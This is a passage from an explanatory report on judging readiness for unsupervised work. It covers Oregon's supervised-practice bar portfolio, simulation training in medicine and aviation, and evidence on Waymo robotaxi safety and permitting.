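Board members and graders the board appoints, some of them judges, grade the portfolios without knowing who wrote them. Under the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), they meet at least four times a year and start by scoring sample writings together so that they apply the same standard. Two examiners read each piece of writing when possible. They check the legal sources and also rely on the supervisor's statement that the legal analysis is correct.

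The graders never see the interviews or negotiations. They read the supervisor's form and the candidate's own account, then decide whether they would let the candidate conduct a similar conversation unsupervised. The Oregon State Bar says it took this "entrustment" question from medicine. But a hospital committee ideally draws on many observers, while an Oregon grader may have one supervisor's account of one conversation. If that supervisor is too generous, the grader has little evidence to correct the mistake.

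Every piece must show minimum competence, and a strong piece can't make up for a weak one. Graders mark a piece "not qualified" if it falls short, and "rejected" if it is unsuitable, for example because it has too little legal analysis. Staff can return work with clerical errors, such as a client's name left in, for the candidate to correct.

*The Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination*, from the Oregon State Bar, requires a candidate to replace a "not qualified" piece with new work, not a revision. The candidate can keep trying, although passing grades expire after three years. The failed piece and its score disappear from the candidate's record once it is replaced, so a candidate who passes eight writings out of eight ends up with the same portfolio as one who passes eight out of 20.

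Candidates also choose what to submit, so a portfolio shows their best work rather than their usual work. A hospital committee that reviews 20 of a resident's charts can choose the charts itself. Oregon's examiners could similarly ask for everything a candidate wrote in a randomly chosen week, but the candidate would have to remove identifying details from all of it and get each client's consent.

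### Results through early 2026

ABA Journal's *As new licensure pathways crop up, how are they doing?* reports figures from the board's annual report. By 5 January 2026, 205 people had applied and the board had accepted 194. By early 2026, 49 had earned a full licence, after an average of just under a year. Most participants worked in small firms, mainly on criminal or family law.

Oregon State Bar's *Justice for the People* puts all 49 admissions in 2025, when 311 lawyers qualified through the bar examination. (The Bar Examiner's *Admissions to the Bar by Examination and by Transferred UBE Score, 2021–2025* (2026) counts 44 portfolio admissions that year.)

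Many of the other 145 may still have been working towards a licence. About nine people applied each month after a busy first month, so roughly 100 of the 145 had probably been in the programme for less than 11 months. The other 50 or so had taken longer or given up. The average time to qualify includes only people who have finished, so it is likely to rise as slower candidates complete the programme.

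Between August 2024 and October 2025, examiners graded 1,333 pieces of work. They passed 1,080 (81%), marked 156 "not qualified" and rejected 97 as unsuitable.

That 81% is a share of pieces of work, so it isn't directly comparable to a bar examination's pass rate, which is a share of people. A candidate needs 12 passing pieces. If each piece had an 81% chance of passing, regardless of how the others did, only about 8% of candidates would pass all 12 at the first attempt, and the average candidate would have to submit about 15. The grading is therefore not a formality, but with unlimited attempts a persistent candidate may eventually get through. People can also retake a bar examination, but they must retake all of it.

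Oregon State Bar's *Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination Grader Feedback on Writings* (2024) reports that graders were impressed by the first submissions. Deborah Merritt, a law professor who advised the programme, told the ABA Journal that the examiners were quite confident that the people they had licensed were at least minimally competent. But these are the opinions of people who run or helped design the programme. The first portfolio lawyers qualified only in 2025, so it is too early to compare their records of complaints and discipline with those of other new lawyers, and a group of 49 would be too small to reveal any but a very large difference.

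### New Hampshire's Daniel Webster Scholars

New Hampshire's alternative to the bar examination is older than Oregon's. Since 2005, the state university's law school has run the Daniel Webster Scholar Honors Program, whose graduates join the state bar without taking the usual examination. Students spend two years on simulations, regular assessments and practical training from volunteer lawyers, judges and court staff. The Bar Examiner reports between 18 and 24 admissions a year from 2021 to 2025.

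In 2015 IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, published an evaluation that used standardised clients, people trained to present the same problem to every lawyer who interviews them. The programme's graduates did better in these interviews than lawyers who had qualified in the usual way.

This is the most direct evidence that an alternative route can produce better beginners, but it has limits. Students weren't randomly assigned to the programme, and those who chose a demanding honours course may already have been better with people. They had also practised with simulations, so the format suited them. With about 20 graduates a year, the programme can supply only a small sample. An interview with a standardised client also tests only one skill, at the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid, and doesn't measure outcomes for real clients.

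The result is stronger evidence for training law students to interview clients than for dropping the bar examination. It also doesn't transfer easily to Oregon, because New Hampshire's students all take the same course at one school, while Oregon's candidates learn from whatever cases their employers have.

### Routes in other states

The ABA Journal describes several newer programmes, which give supervised work very different weight.

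| State | Who can use the route | Supervised work | What else decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Graduates who miss the bar examination's pass mark by no more than 10 points | Two years in government, a non-profit or a rural area | Approval by the supervisor and by a judge or outside lawyer |
| South Dakota | Up to ten students at the state's only law school | 500 hours of public service | A portfolio reviewed for minimum competence |
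| Utah | Candidates who choose it | 240 hours | A written performance examination |
| Nevada | All candidates | A period of supervised practice | Tests, beginning with one on basic law |

Arizona relies most on the supervisor's judgement, but only for people who have nearly passed the examination. By early March 2026, 14 of them had completed their first year. In South Dakota, all nine students in the first group completed their portfolios. Neil Fulton, dean of the law school there, calls the standards for competence "squishy". He opposes a proposal to open the route to existing graduates because the proposal sets no independent standard.

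Utah was accepting its first applicants in spring 2026, and Nevada planned its first test for May. Delaware and Minnesota were drafting proposals, while Connecticut and New Mexico were setting up committees. Washington had approved the idea but not launched a programme. *New Pathways to Practice* (Pampena, 2026) describes Washington's proposed route as a portfolio similar to Oregon's. Wisconsin has gone further since 1870, admitting graduates of its own law schools without the usual examination or a required period of supervised practice.

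### Supervisors, cost and portability

Critics worry that supervisors will differ in how much they teach and how strictly they judge. Oregon partly addresses this by leaving the final decision to examiners who have never met the candidate. They can fail weak writing without facing the person who wrote it, which should reduce the "failure to fail" seen in hospitals. Bar examiners can also disagree about an essay, but all candidates answer the same questions and no employer influences what the examiners see. Inconsistency is therefore a stronger objection to the portfolio than to the bar examination, especially for interviews and negotiations.

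The route also takes a lot of lawyers' time. Pampena describes Bayley Rea, who failed the bar examination after studying for it in intensive care units while her father was dying. Rea then persuaded a law firm in a town of about 7,000 people to take her on, and completed the portfolio in about seven months. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank, compared the work to carrying one and a half times her normal caseload, because she had to review everything Rea wrote. The firm gained a lawyer in an area where few want to work. Hasenbank thinks the portfolio may be harder than the examination in some respects, but she isn't a neutral judge, since her firm had just hired Rea.

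Grading also takes time. If two examiners read every piece of writing, each candidate needs at least 20 gradings, even if none fails. Staff warned in the Oregon State Bar's *October SPPE Grading Information* (2025) that they had received too many submissions to check for small errors in advance. Only about half of the graders return for later sessions.

Candidates pay $1,000 to apply, $500 a year for the provisional licence and $150 a year for the online grading system, but they earn a salary while they qualify, whereas many bar candidates study for months without pay. Candidates also depend on finding a willing employer, as articling students do in Canada. A shortage of employers matters less in Oregon than in Canada because a graduate who can't find one can still take the bar examination.

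A portfolio licence is less portable than one earned by examination. Many states accept scores from the Uniform Bar Examination, which Oregon uses, but no other state accepts a completed Oregon portfolio. After a few years in practice, lawyers can often join another state's bar without a new examination. Eight states, including California and Florida, don't allow this for any Oregon lawyer, however they qualified. Another 14 require applicants to have passed a "written bar examination", and the Oregon State Bar says that nobody has yet tested whether a portfolio counts.

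Some lawyers have little need to transfer their licence to another state. Lewis & Clark Law School's *A New Gateway to Practice* quotes a candidate who planned to practise immigration law. Because immigration law is federal, an Oregon licence would let her appear in immigration courts across the country.

### Help from colleagues and AI

Lawyers rarely write alone, so Oregon lets candidates include other people's work in a portfolio if they disclose it. The supervisor must confirm that the portfolio contains enough of the candidate's own knowledge, analysis and writing for examiners to judge.

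Candidates may also use an AI system to write a first draft. They must submit that draft, explain how they used the system and highlight their changes. Only the changed words count towards the minimum length. If an AI system drafts a 1,800-word memo and the candidate rewrites 600 words, the memo can't be one of the three long pieces.

These rules depend on candidates' honesty, because a candidate could use an AI draft without disclosing it and a busy supervisor might not notice. A supervised bar examination gives much better evidence of who wrote the answers, but it doesn't show whether the candidate can find the mistakes in an AI system's draft, which a new lawyer may have to do every day. The programme doesn't require an examiner to question candidates about a memo they submitted, but Oregon could add this to test authorship, as an obstetrician questions a resident before letting her manage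 births with less supervision.

### A narrow record and a general licence

The portfolio can also be very narrow. The Oregon State Bar tells candidates that a prosecutor or defence lawyer could submit eight writings on different issues under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule on searches and seizures. Candidates must have passed law school courses in eight subjects, including contracts, property and evidence, but the examiners may never see them apply most of that law. A bar examination covers more subjects, though it leaves out whole fields, such as immigration.

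The supervised portfolio and the bar examination lead to the same general licence. A candidate who has spent a year on divorces can't defend a private client alone in a felony case while the provisional licence lasts. That restriction ends on full admission, even if the candidate has never worked on a felony.

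## Simulation of emergencies that trainees rarely see

Unlike a new lawyer, who can turn down a first felony case, an anaesthetist has to handle an emergency that begins during an operation. One such emergency is malignant hyperthermia, an inherited disorder in which certain anaesthetic drugs make a patient's muscles stiffen and overheat. *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* (Neville, de Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that it killed 80% of affected patients in the 1960s and kills about 10% now that it can be treated with the drug dantrolene. It occurs in about one in 15,000 children under anaesthesia and one in 50,000 to 100,000 adults.

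A resident who anaesthetises 1,500 adults during training therefore has at most about a 3% chance of seeing a case, so almost every resident's supervised record will contain no evidence of how they would handle one. Airline pilots may also retire without ever losing an engine at take-off. Hospitals and airlines fill this gap by simulating these emergencies.

### A staged crisis in the operating room

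Neville's team, in São Paulo, put 15 pairs of anaesthesia residents through a simulated case. Only three of the 30 had seen a confirmed or suspected case in a patient during their specialist training. Each pair had a five-minute briefing on the equipment and the task. A mannequin that breathes and has a pulse represented a young woman who needed urgent orthopaedic surgery, and trained students played the surgeon, the nurses and an intensive care doctor. After the residents had put the patient to sleep, the carbon dioxide in her breath rose, her heart sped up and her muscles stiffened. She then got better or worse depending on what they did. After about 20 minutes an intensive care doctor took over, and an instructor spent another 20 minutes debriefing the pair.

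Two observers scored each pair from video. A pair that was slow to stop the triggering anaesthetic or to give dantrolene would have scored zero for technical skill, but no pair was. Pairs that could consult a poster or a phone app averaged 83 points out of 95, while pairs with neither averaged 74.

But all the residents had attended a two-hour class on malignant hyperthermia a week earlier, so they had good reason to expect it. The session was a much better test of whether they could treat the crisis than of whether they would recognise one they weren't expecting.

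### Practising until the trainee passes

In mastery learning, each trainee practises with feedback until they reach a passing standard, whereas many courses give every trainee the same number of hours. In *Cost of simulation-based mastery learning for abdominal ultrasound*, the 21 trainees who reached the standard took between 80 minutes and four and a half hours on the simulator. Three others had not reached it after four weeks.

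*Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy* (Loke, Rogers and Salzman, 2026) applies the method to a rare procedure in which a doctor cuts into the windpipe of a patient who can't get air any other way. A panel of doctors set the passing score at 26 of 27 steps done correctly. None of the 56 residents passed at first, and their average was 14. They then watched a 12-minute video and practised individually for half an hour. About ten weeks later, 33 of them passed, and the other 23 passed after another half hour of practice.

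Five months later only 40 of the 56 still met the standard, and senior residents had kept the skill no better than first-years. This supports giving a permission an expiry date, as ten Cate and Taylor recommend. Some of those who failed might still have saved a patient, because the most commonly missed step was collecting spare intubation equipment. On the other hand, the procedure may be harder on a real patient, since the plastic neck didn't bleed.

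Experience with patients doesn't guarantee passing a simulated test either. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* describes a study in which none of 17 trainees passed a simulated catheter test, although most had inserted catheters in patients. They may have learned little from those cases, or the checklist may have included steps that don't matter. Researchers have to track patients' outcomes to find out which explanation is right.

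### Central lines and infections

A central line is a catheter that a doctor threads into a large vein, and bacteria on it can infect the blood. In *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, Barsuk, Cohen, Feinglass and colleagues (2009) trained 92 residents by mastery learning at a Chicago teaching hospital. In the intensive care unit where the residents worked, infections fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one catheter in place for one day). Another unit in the same hospital averaged 5.03 over the 32-month study.

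Anything else that changed at the same time could explain a difference between before and after. Muder, in *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*, notes that the hospital had introduced hand hygiene rules, full body drapes and a better skin disinfectant in August 2005, before the simulator training began in December 2006. Those measures are therefore unlikely to account for the whole drop, although staff may have become better at following them. The other unit was a poor match because its infection rate was higher than even the trained unit's pre-training rate.

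The result held up in a second hospital. In *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections*, Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues required residents at a community hospital to pass the simulator test before they cared for intensive care patients. The unit had 20 infections in 5,235 catheter-days before the course and six in 4,670 afterwards, compared with about 18 expected at the old rate. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the rate was 74% lower, with a margin of error from 26% to 91%.

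*The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care* lists further studies of central line training, several of which also used earlier patients as the comparison. The list includes one randomised trial, in which 90 simulator-trained doctors got the needle in on the first attempt more often than 95 taught by "see one, do one, teach one". The trial is better evidence that the skill carries over to patients, but not that the training prevents infections.

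### Shoulder dystocia in Bristol

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Pulling too hard can damage the nerves to the baby's arm. In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol started a one-day emergencies course for its maternity staff, including 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia. Tim Draycott, Joanna Crofts and colleagues compared births before and after the course began. The table uses data from the longest follow-up, *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016). Its last row shows injuries divided by total births, with the birth totals taken from a review of the course by Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (2025).

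| | 1996–99 (before) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Cases in which staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46.3% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Babies with a nerve injury | 24 (7.4% of cases) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| These injuries per 1,000 births | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last row matters because training also teaches staff to recognise and record mild cases, which seldom cause injury. Recording more of these cases lowers the injury rate per case even if just as many babies are injured. In Bristol, staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 2.0% of births before the course and 3.3% in the last period. Injuries per birth fell by about 70% soon after training began and hardly changed after that, so most of the later drop in injuries per case probably came from recording more cases.

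The early fall is large but based on small numbers, from 24 injuries to six. 2 Minute Medicine's *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training* notes that caesareans also became more common, which may have prevented some difficult births. Draycott had also consulted for the company that makes the training mannequin, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder dystocia training improves neonatal outcomes* (2008).

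The same pattern appears less clearly at other hospitals. *Interventions to decrease complications after shoulder dystocia* (Wagner, Bell and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 before-and-after studies covering 428,552 deliveries. Injuries fell from 12.1% to 5.7% of recorded cases, but the share of vaginal births recorded as shoulder dystocia rose from 1.2% to 1.7%. Across all births, the risk of injury roughly halved, with a margin of error from a 79% decrease to a 26% increase. Only two of the studies followed injured babies for a year, and their results conflicted on whether lasting injuries had become rarer. In *Simulation in shoulder dystocia*, recorded cases doubled after training and the injury rate per case did not fall.

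A course can also seem more effective than it is when it starts after a bad year. Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* that a Texas hospital began training in 2024 because injuries had risen the year before. Injuries then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, a difference that chance could explain. Some improvement was likely even without the training, just as a resident's results are likely to improve after a bad run.

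*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that avoided most of these problems. Twelve maternity units started the Bristol course at different times, in random order. The researchers counted babies who, five minutes after birth, had a low score on the Apgar scale, which rates a newborn's condition. Among 87,204 births, the odds of a low score were 21% lower after the planned start dates, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers used the units' actual start dates, they found no difference.

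Two units never ran the course, and the others varied widely in what they taught. Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose own hospital uses the course, argue that it works if hospitals use the original materials and repeat it every year. The trial didn't measure nerve injuries, so it doesn't contradict the Bristol results, but it suggests that a hospital can't count on matching them by buying the course.

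### Half of a nursing student's clinical hours

American nursing schools have trouble finding enough hospital placements, and many asked their state boards to let them use simulation instead. The boards' national council ran a randomised trial, reported in *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014). Students at ten schools spent up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their clinical hours in simulation, and 666 completed the study. At graduation, the three groups did not differ detectably in their instructors' ratings, a knowledge test or the pass rate in the licensing examination. Managers also rated graduates from the three groups similarly during their first six months at work.

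This is a much stronger design than a before-and-after comparison, but the trial didn't track how patients fared. Most ratings that supervisors gave doctors failed to predict patient outcomes, so nurses with similar ratings could still differ in how their patients fare. Every student also spent at least half of their clinical hours with real patients, so the trial supports replacing some supervised work with simulation, but not all of it.

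### Supervisors' ratings compared with simulated emergencies

A hospital can also use a simulator to check its entrustment decisions. Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, tested 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants who work in neurological intensive care at five American hospitals. Each managed two staged emergencies alone, with a researcher playing the nurse. The first patient had bleeding around the brain and then septic shock, and the second had a head injury, rising pressure in the skull and a failing airway. Raters watched videos of the sessions and checked for 43 actions.

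Doctors had rated how much supervision each person needed, and their ratings correlated moderately with the simulator scores (0.57). Ratings by senior nurse practitioners and physician assistants, available for 17 participants, did not correlate with the scores (−0.02). Harrison and colleagues suggest that these seniors see less of the participants' work because they rarely treat patients alongside them.

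However, members of the research team gave the supervision ratings and scored the videos, and they knew who the participants were, so they may have been more generous when scoring people they already trusted. The doctors' ratings followed length of experience even more closely (0.85), so they may partly reflect seniority. For the airway emergency, the doctors' ratings did not detectably predict performance, and participants rated themselves higher than the doctors did, so a hospital would have the most reason to test this skill directly.

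### Airline pilots and the stall

Aviation has gone furthest in making simulation part of licensing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which emergencies American airline pilots must practise and sets standards for the simulators. It changes both after accidents, and had to after a crash in which earlier simulator training may have contributed to the pilot's mistake.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft is already sinking. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* explains that airlines' approved simulator sessions covered only the approach to a stall, and taught pilots to hold their altitude. In February 2009 the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 repeatedly pulled the nose up in a stall near Buffalo, New York. The crash killed 50 people, according to Safety+Health's *Rule increases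 training requirements for commercial pilots*. Nobody can be sure why the captain pulled back, but doing so was consistent with what the training had rewarded. Flight Safety Foundation (2011) describes a wider problem of pilots using recovery techniques that work in a simulator but would fail in an aeroplane.

After Congress demanded changes, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft tilts or pitches far outside normal flight. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. A second rule in 2016 set new standards for the simulators, according to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training*, because pilots can't learn to recover from a full stall in a simulator that reproduces it badly.

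Engineers have little data on how airliners behave in a full stall because crews avoid stalling. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* tested three ways of simulating a full stall in a Boeing 737-800. One model matched flight-test measurements, while another combined calculations, wind tunnel data and a test pilot's opinion. The researchers then asked test pilots who had stalled a real 737 to fly the simulator. Hospitals could similarly ask anaesthetists who have treated malignant hyperthermia whether a crisis simulated on a mannequin resembles a real one.

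Pilots also need to respond to stalls they aren't expecting. Landman (2023) trained 40 airline pilots in one of two ways and then gave them a surprise test. Pilots who had let stalls develop past the alarms in training lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more time pressure than those who had practised recovering at once. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though that difference could be due to chance. Landman concluded that experiencing a developing stall helps pilots overall.

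It will be hard to show that the new training saves lives, because stall accidents are rare. Aviation Week counts 20 among large jets and turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008, or about three every two years. Even if training halved that rate, it would take many years to distinguish the improvement from chance.

### Simulated driving for autonomous cars

Companies that build driverless cars have the same difficulty with rare events. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. Its engineers can replay a recorded drive and change what the car does, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead when it yielded. Older methods rebuild the scene from the recording, and the image degrades if the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the street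 from there.

Waymo's new simulator generates the missing views as both camera images and lidar (distances measured by laser). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can add vehicles, change the traffic lights or ask for fog. They can also create events that the cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that traditional simulators are limited by the data a company collects on the road.

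A resident might face a simulated crisis once a year, whereas engineers can run the same version of the software through an event thousands of times. But the number of runs can give false confidence. Let *f* be how often an event happens per mile and *q* the chance that the software crashes the car when it does. The crash rate from that event is then

*f* × *q*

Estimating *f* requires records from real roads, and the simulator estimates *q*. If an event happens once in 10 million miles and the software crashes in two of 1,000 simulated runs, the estimate is one crash in 5 billion miles. But if the real event is harder than the simulated one and the software would crash in 20% of cases, the true rate is one crash in 50 million miles, a hundred times higher. Running more simulations would make the estimate of the simulated crash rate more precise but would not correct this error. The rule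 of three has the same limitation, since a simulator record with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in that simulator.

A company can test how well its simulator matches reality by setting aside some recorded near misses, simulating each from the same starting point, and comparing the results with what the car and the other drivers did. Waymo's announcement shows realistic scenes but reports no such comparison. The company may have no recording of a tornado from its own sensors, so the simulator is hardest to check for the events where it is most useful.

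Engineers, like instructors writing a scenario, have to think of an event before they can simulate it. Anaesthetists can rehearse malignant hyperthermia because earlier patients died of it, and American airlines did not have to teach recovery from a full stall until after Colgan Air's crash. A model trained on videos can generate combinations nobody has recorded, but neither the engineers nor the model can list every event a car will meet.

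## Robotaxis from safety drivers to open service

Engineers can't simulate events that nobody has thought of, so driverless car companies also test on public roads. They start with a person at the wheel and later remove that person, which makes robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) a large and well-documented example of staged autonomy.

### From a safety driver to an empty seat

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company enters a new place. Staff first drive the cars by hand. The software then drives while a trained safety driver sits ready to take over. Once Waymo judges the software ready, it removes the safety driver. Waymo has usually carried its own employees first, then selected riders, and finally anyone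 with the app.

Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix since 2017. In early 2020, only 5% to 10% of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides there were driverless. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, reports that the company opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Waymo also introduced freeway rides in stages, starting with employees, who began riding on Phoenix freeways without a safety driver in January 2024. The public followed in November 2025.

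A safety driver provides direct supervision, which is level 2 on the hospital scale. Once the driver is gone, Waymo's remote staff can respond to the car's requests and give it directions, but they don't steer or brake. They are like an attending who can answer the phone but can't come to the ward, so the car has to detect when it needs help.

Each permission applies within an operational design domain, which sets the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which the car may drive itself. Similarly, a resident might be allowed to manage only uncomplicated births. A company can widen the domain in small steps, for example to include denser fog or another suburb.

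### Permits and test miles in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (open service). The DMV adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Automotive Fleet reports that a company testing ordinary cars must drive 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, the software and the way the company runs them are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

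Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a permit holder needs a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and that getting one can require more test miles and further safety evidence.

The mileage rule is a weak test by itself. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a driver twice as dangerous would have a 69% chance. The required miles are therefore like a surgical resident's minimum number of operations, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

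### How Waymo decides that a stage is complete

Waymo published its method in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The company reviews one configuration at a time, meaning a particular combination of software version, vehicle and use. It applies twelve criteria, some about the car's behaviour and others about the company's work, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known hazard.

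For one criterion, engineers use data from road tests, earlier service and simulation to estimate how often the new version will crash, then compare the estimate with human crash rates. For another, they test the software in conflicts that other road users start and compare its performance with a model of an attentive, sober driver. They also check how often the car breaks traffic rules and how often it stops or gets stranded where it shouldn't.

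The staff member in charge of each method writes a report. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can approve a release with conditions, by limiting the weather the cars may drive in, the number of miles the fleet may drive or how fast the software rolls out across the fleet. The board's decision resembles an entrustment decision more than an examination mark.

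This chain differs from a hospital committee in two important ways. Everyone in it, including the people who check the process, works for the company that wants to sell the rides. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what result would make it refuse a release. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study based on interviews at several companies, found no agreed way to tell when the evidence is good enough for release, which may partly explain the omission.

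### Why takeovers are a poor measure

For years, the public judged test fleets mainly by disengagements, the occasions when the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. California required companies to report them every year, and newspapers ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban roads, where its safety drivers take over once every 20,000 miles, and another tests in a crowded city centre, where its drivers take over once every 5,000 miles. Engineers replay the takeovers in simulation and find that one in four of the suburban ones would have ended in a crash, compared with one in 50 of the city ones. Without their drivers, the suburban cars would have crashed once every 80,000 miles and the city cars once every 250,000, even though the suburban drivers took over only a quarter as often.

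The number of takeovers also depends on the safety driver. A cautious driver takes over early and makes the software look worse, while an inattentive one makes it look better. A company that wants a good score can tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. The forms surgeons fill out about how much help a resident needed have the same weakness.

### RAND's 275 million miles

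Crashes are a better measure, but the worst ones are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths in *n* miles has a death rate of at most 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Setting that equal to the human rate gives

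*n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years without a death just to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', after a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

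Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. The website Driverless Future objected that this kind of calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is a fair point because engineers keep changing the software. But if an update can alter the failure rate, miles driven with an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one, so the company may need even more miles.

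Waymo's history supports RAND's conclusion. By September 2020, just before it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, its cars had covered 74,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Even with no injury crashes, that distance would show only that such crashes happened less than once every 25,000 miles or so, while human drivers in Phoenix have about one every 510,000 miles. Waymo had to rely instead on about 20 million miles of self-driving, nearly all with a safety driver, and on simulation and track tests.

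### The record after 271 million miles

Waymo has since driven enough miles to measure injuries well. It passed a million driverless miles by early 2023 and had driven 271.3 million through June 2026, according to its safety data page. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with the company's estimate for human drivers. It includes every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault.

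| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways, then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them.

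Without that last adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison doesn't use the adjustment and shows the same 82% reduction. A car's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, so empty robotaxis don't explain the result either.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's safety claims using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Although the method relies on the researchers' judgement about what people would report, the results support Waymo's main claim about injuries.

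Critics object more to what the comparison leaves out. Phil Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that average failure rates are only part of safety, because a system might shift risk from one group to another or drive negligently in particular situations. Waymo's figures don't suggest that it has shifted risk to people outside cars, since crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower. But crash figures don't include cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) says a Waymo blocked one for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

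The "human drivers" that robotaxis are compared with include drunk and exhausted ones. That is the right comparison for asking whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi with a sober, experienced driver would want a comparison with drivers like that one, but Waymo points out that nobody publishes the mileage data it would require.

### What the miles cannot yet show about deaths

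Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't prove that the cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which Waymo acknowledges is too few for a comparison. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the city streets in Waymo's data.

RAND's figure of 275 million miles also applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The robotaxi was not to blame, but RAND's benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

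Indirect evidence gives good reason to expect fewer deaths with Waymo than with human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over Waymo's miles, and Waymo had about three. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, the company chose and ran the simulation itself.

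Pooling miles from different software versions is harder to fix. Waymo combines the miles of every version since it began, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The combined record is a reasonable measure of what the company has done for road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next version it installs.

### The safety driver in Tempe

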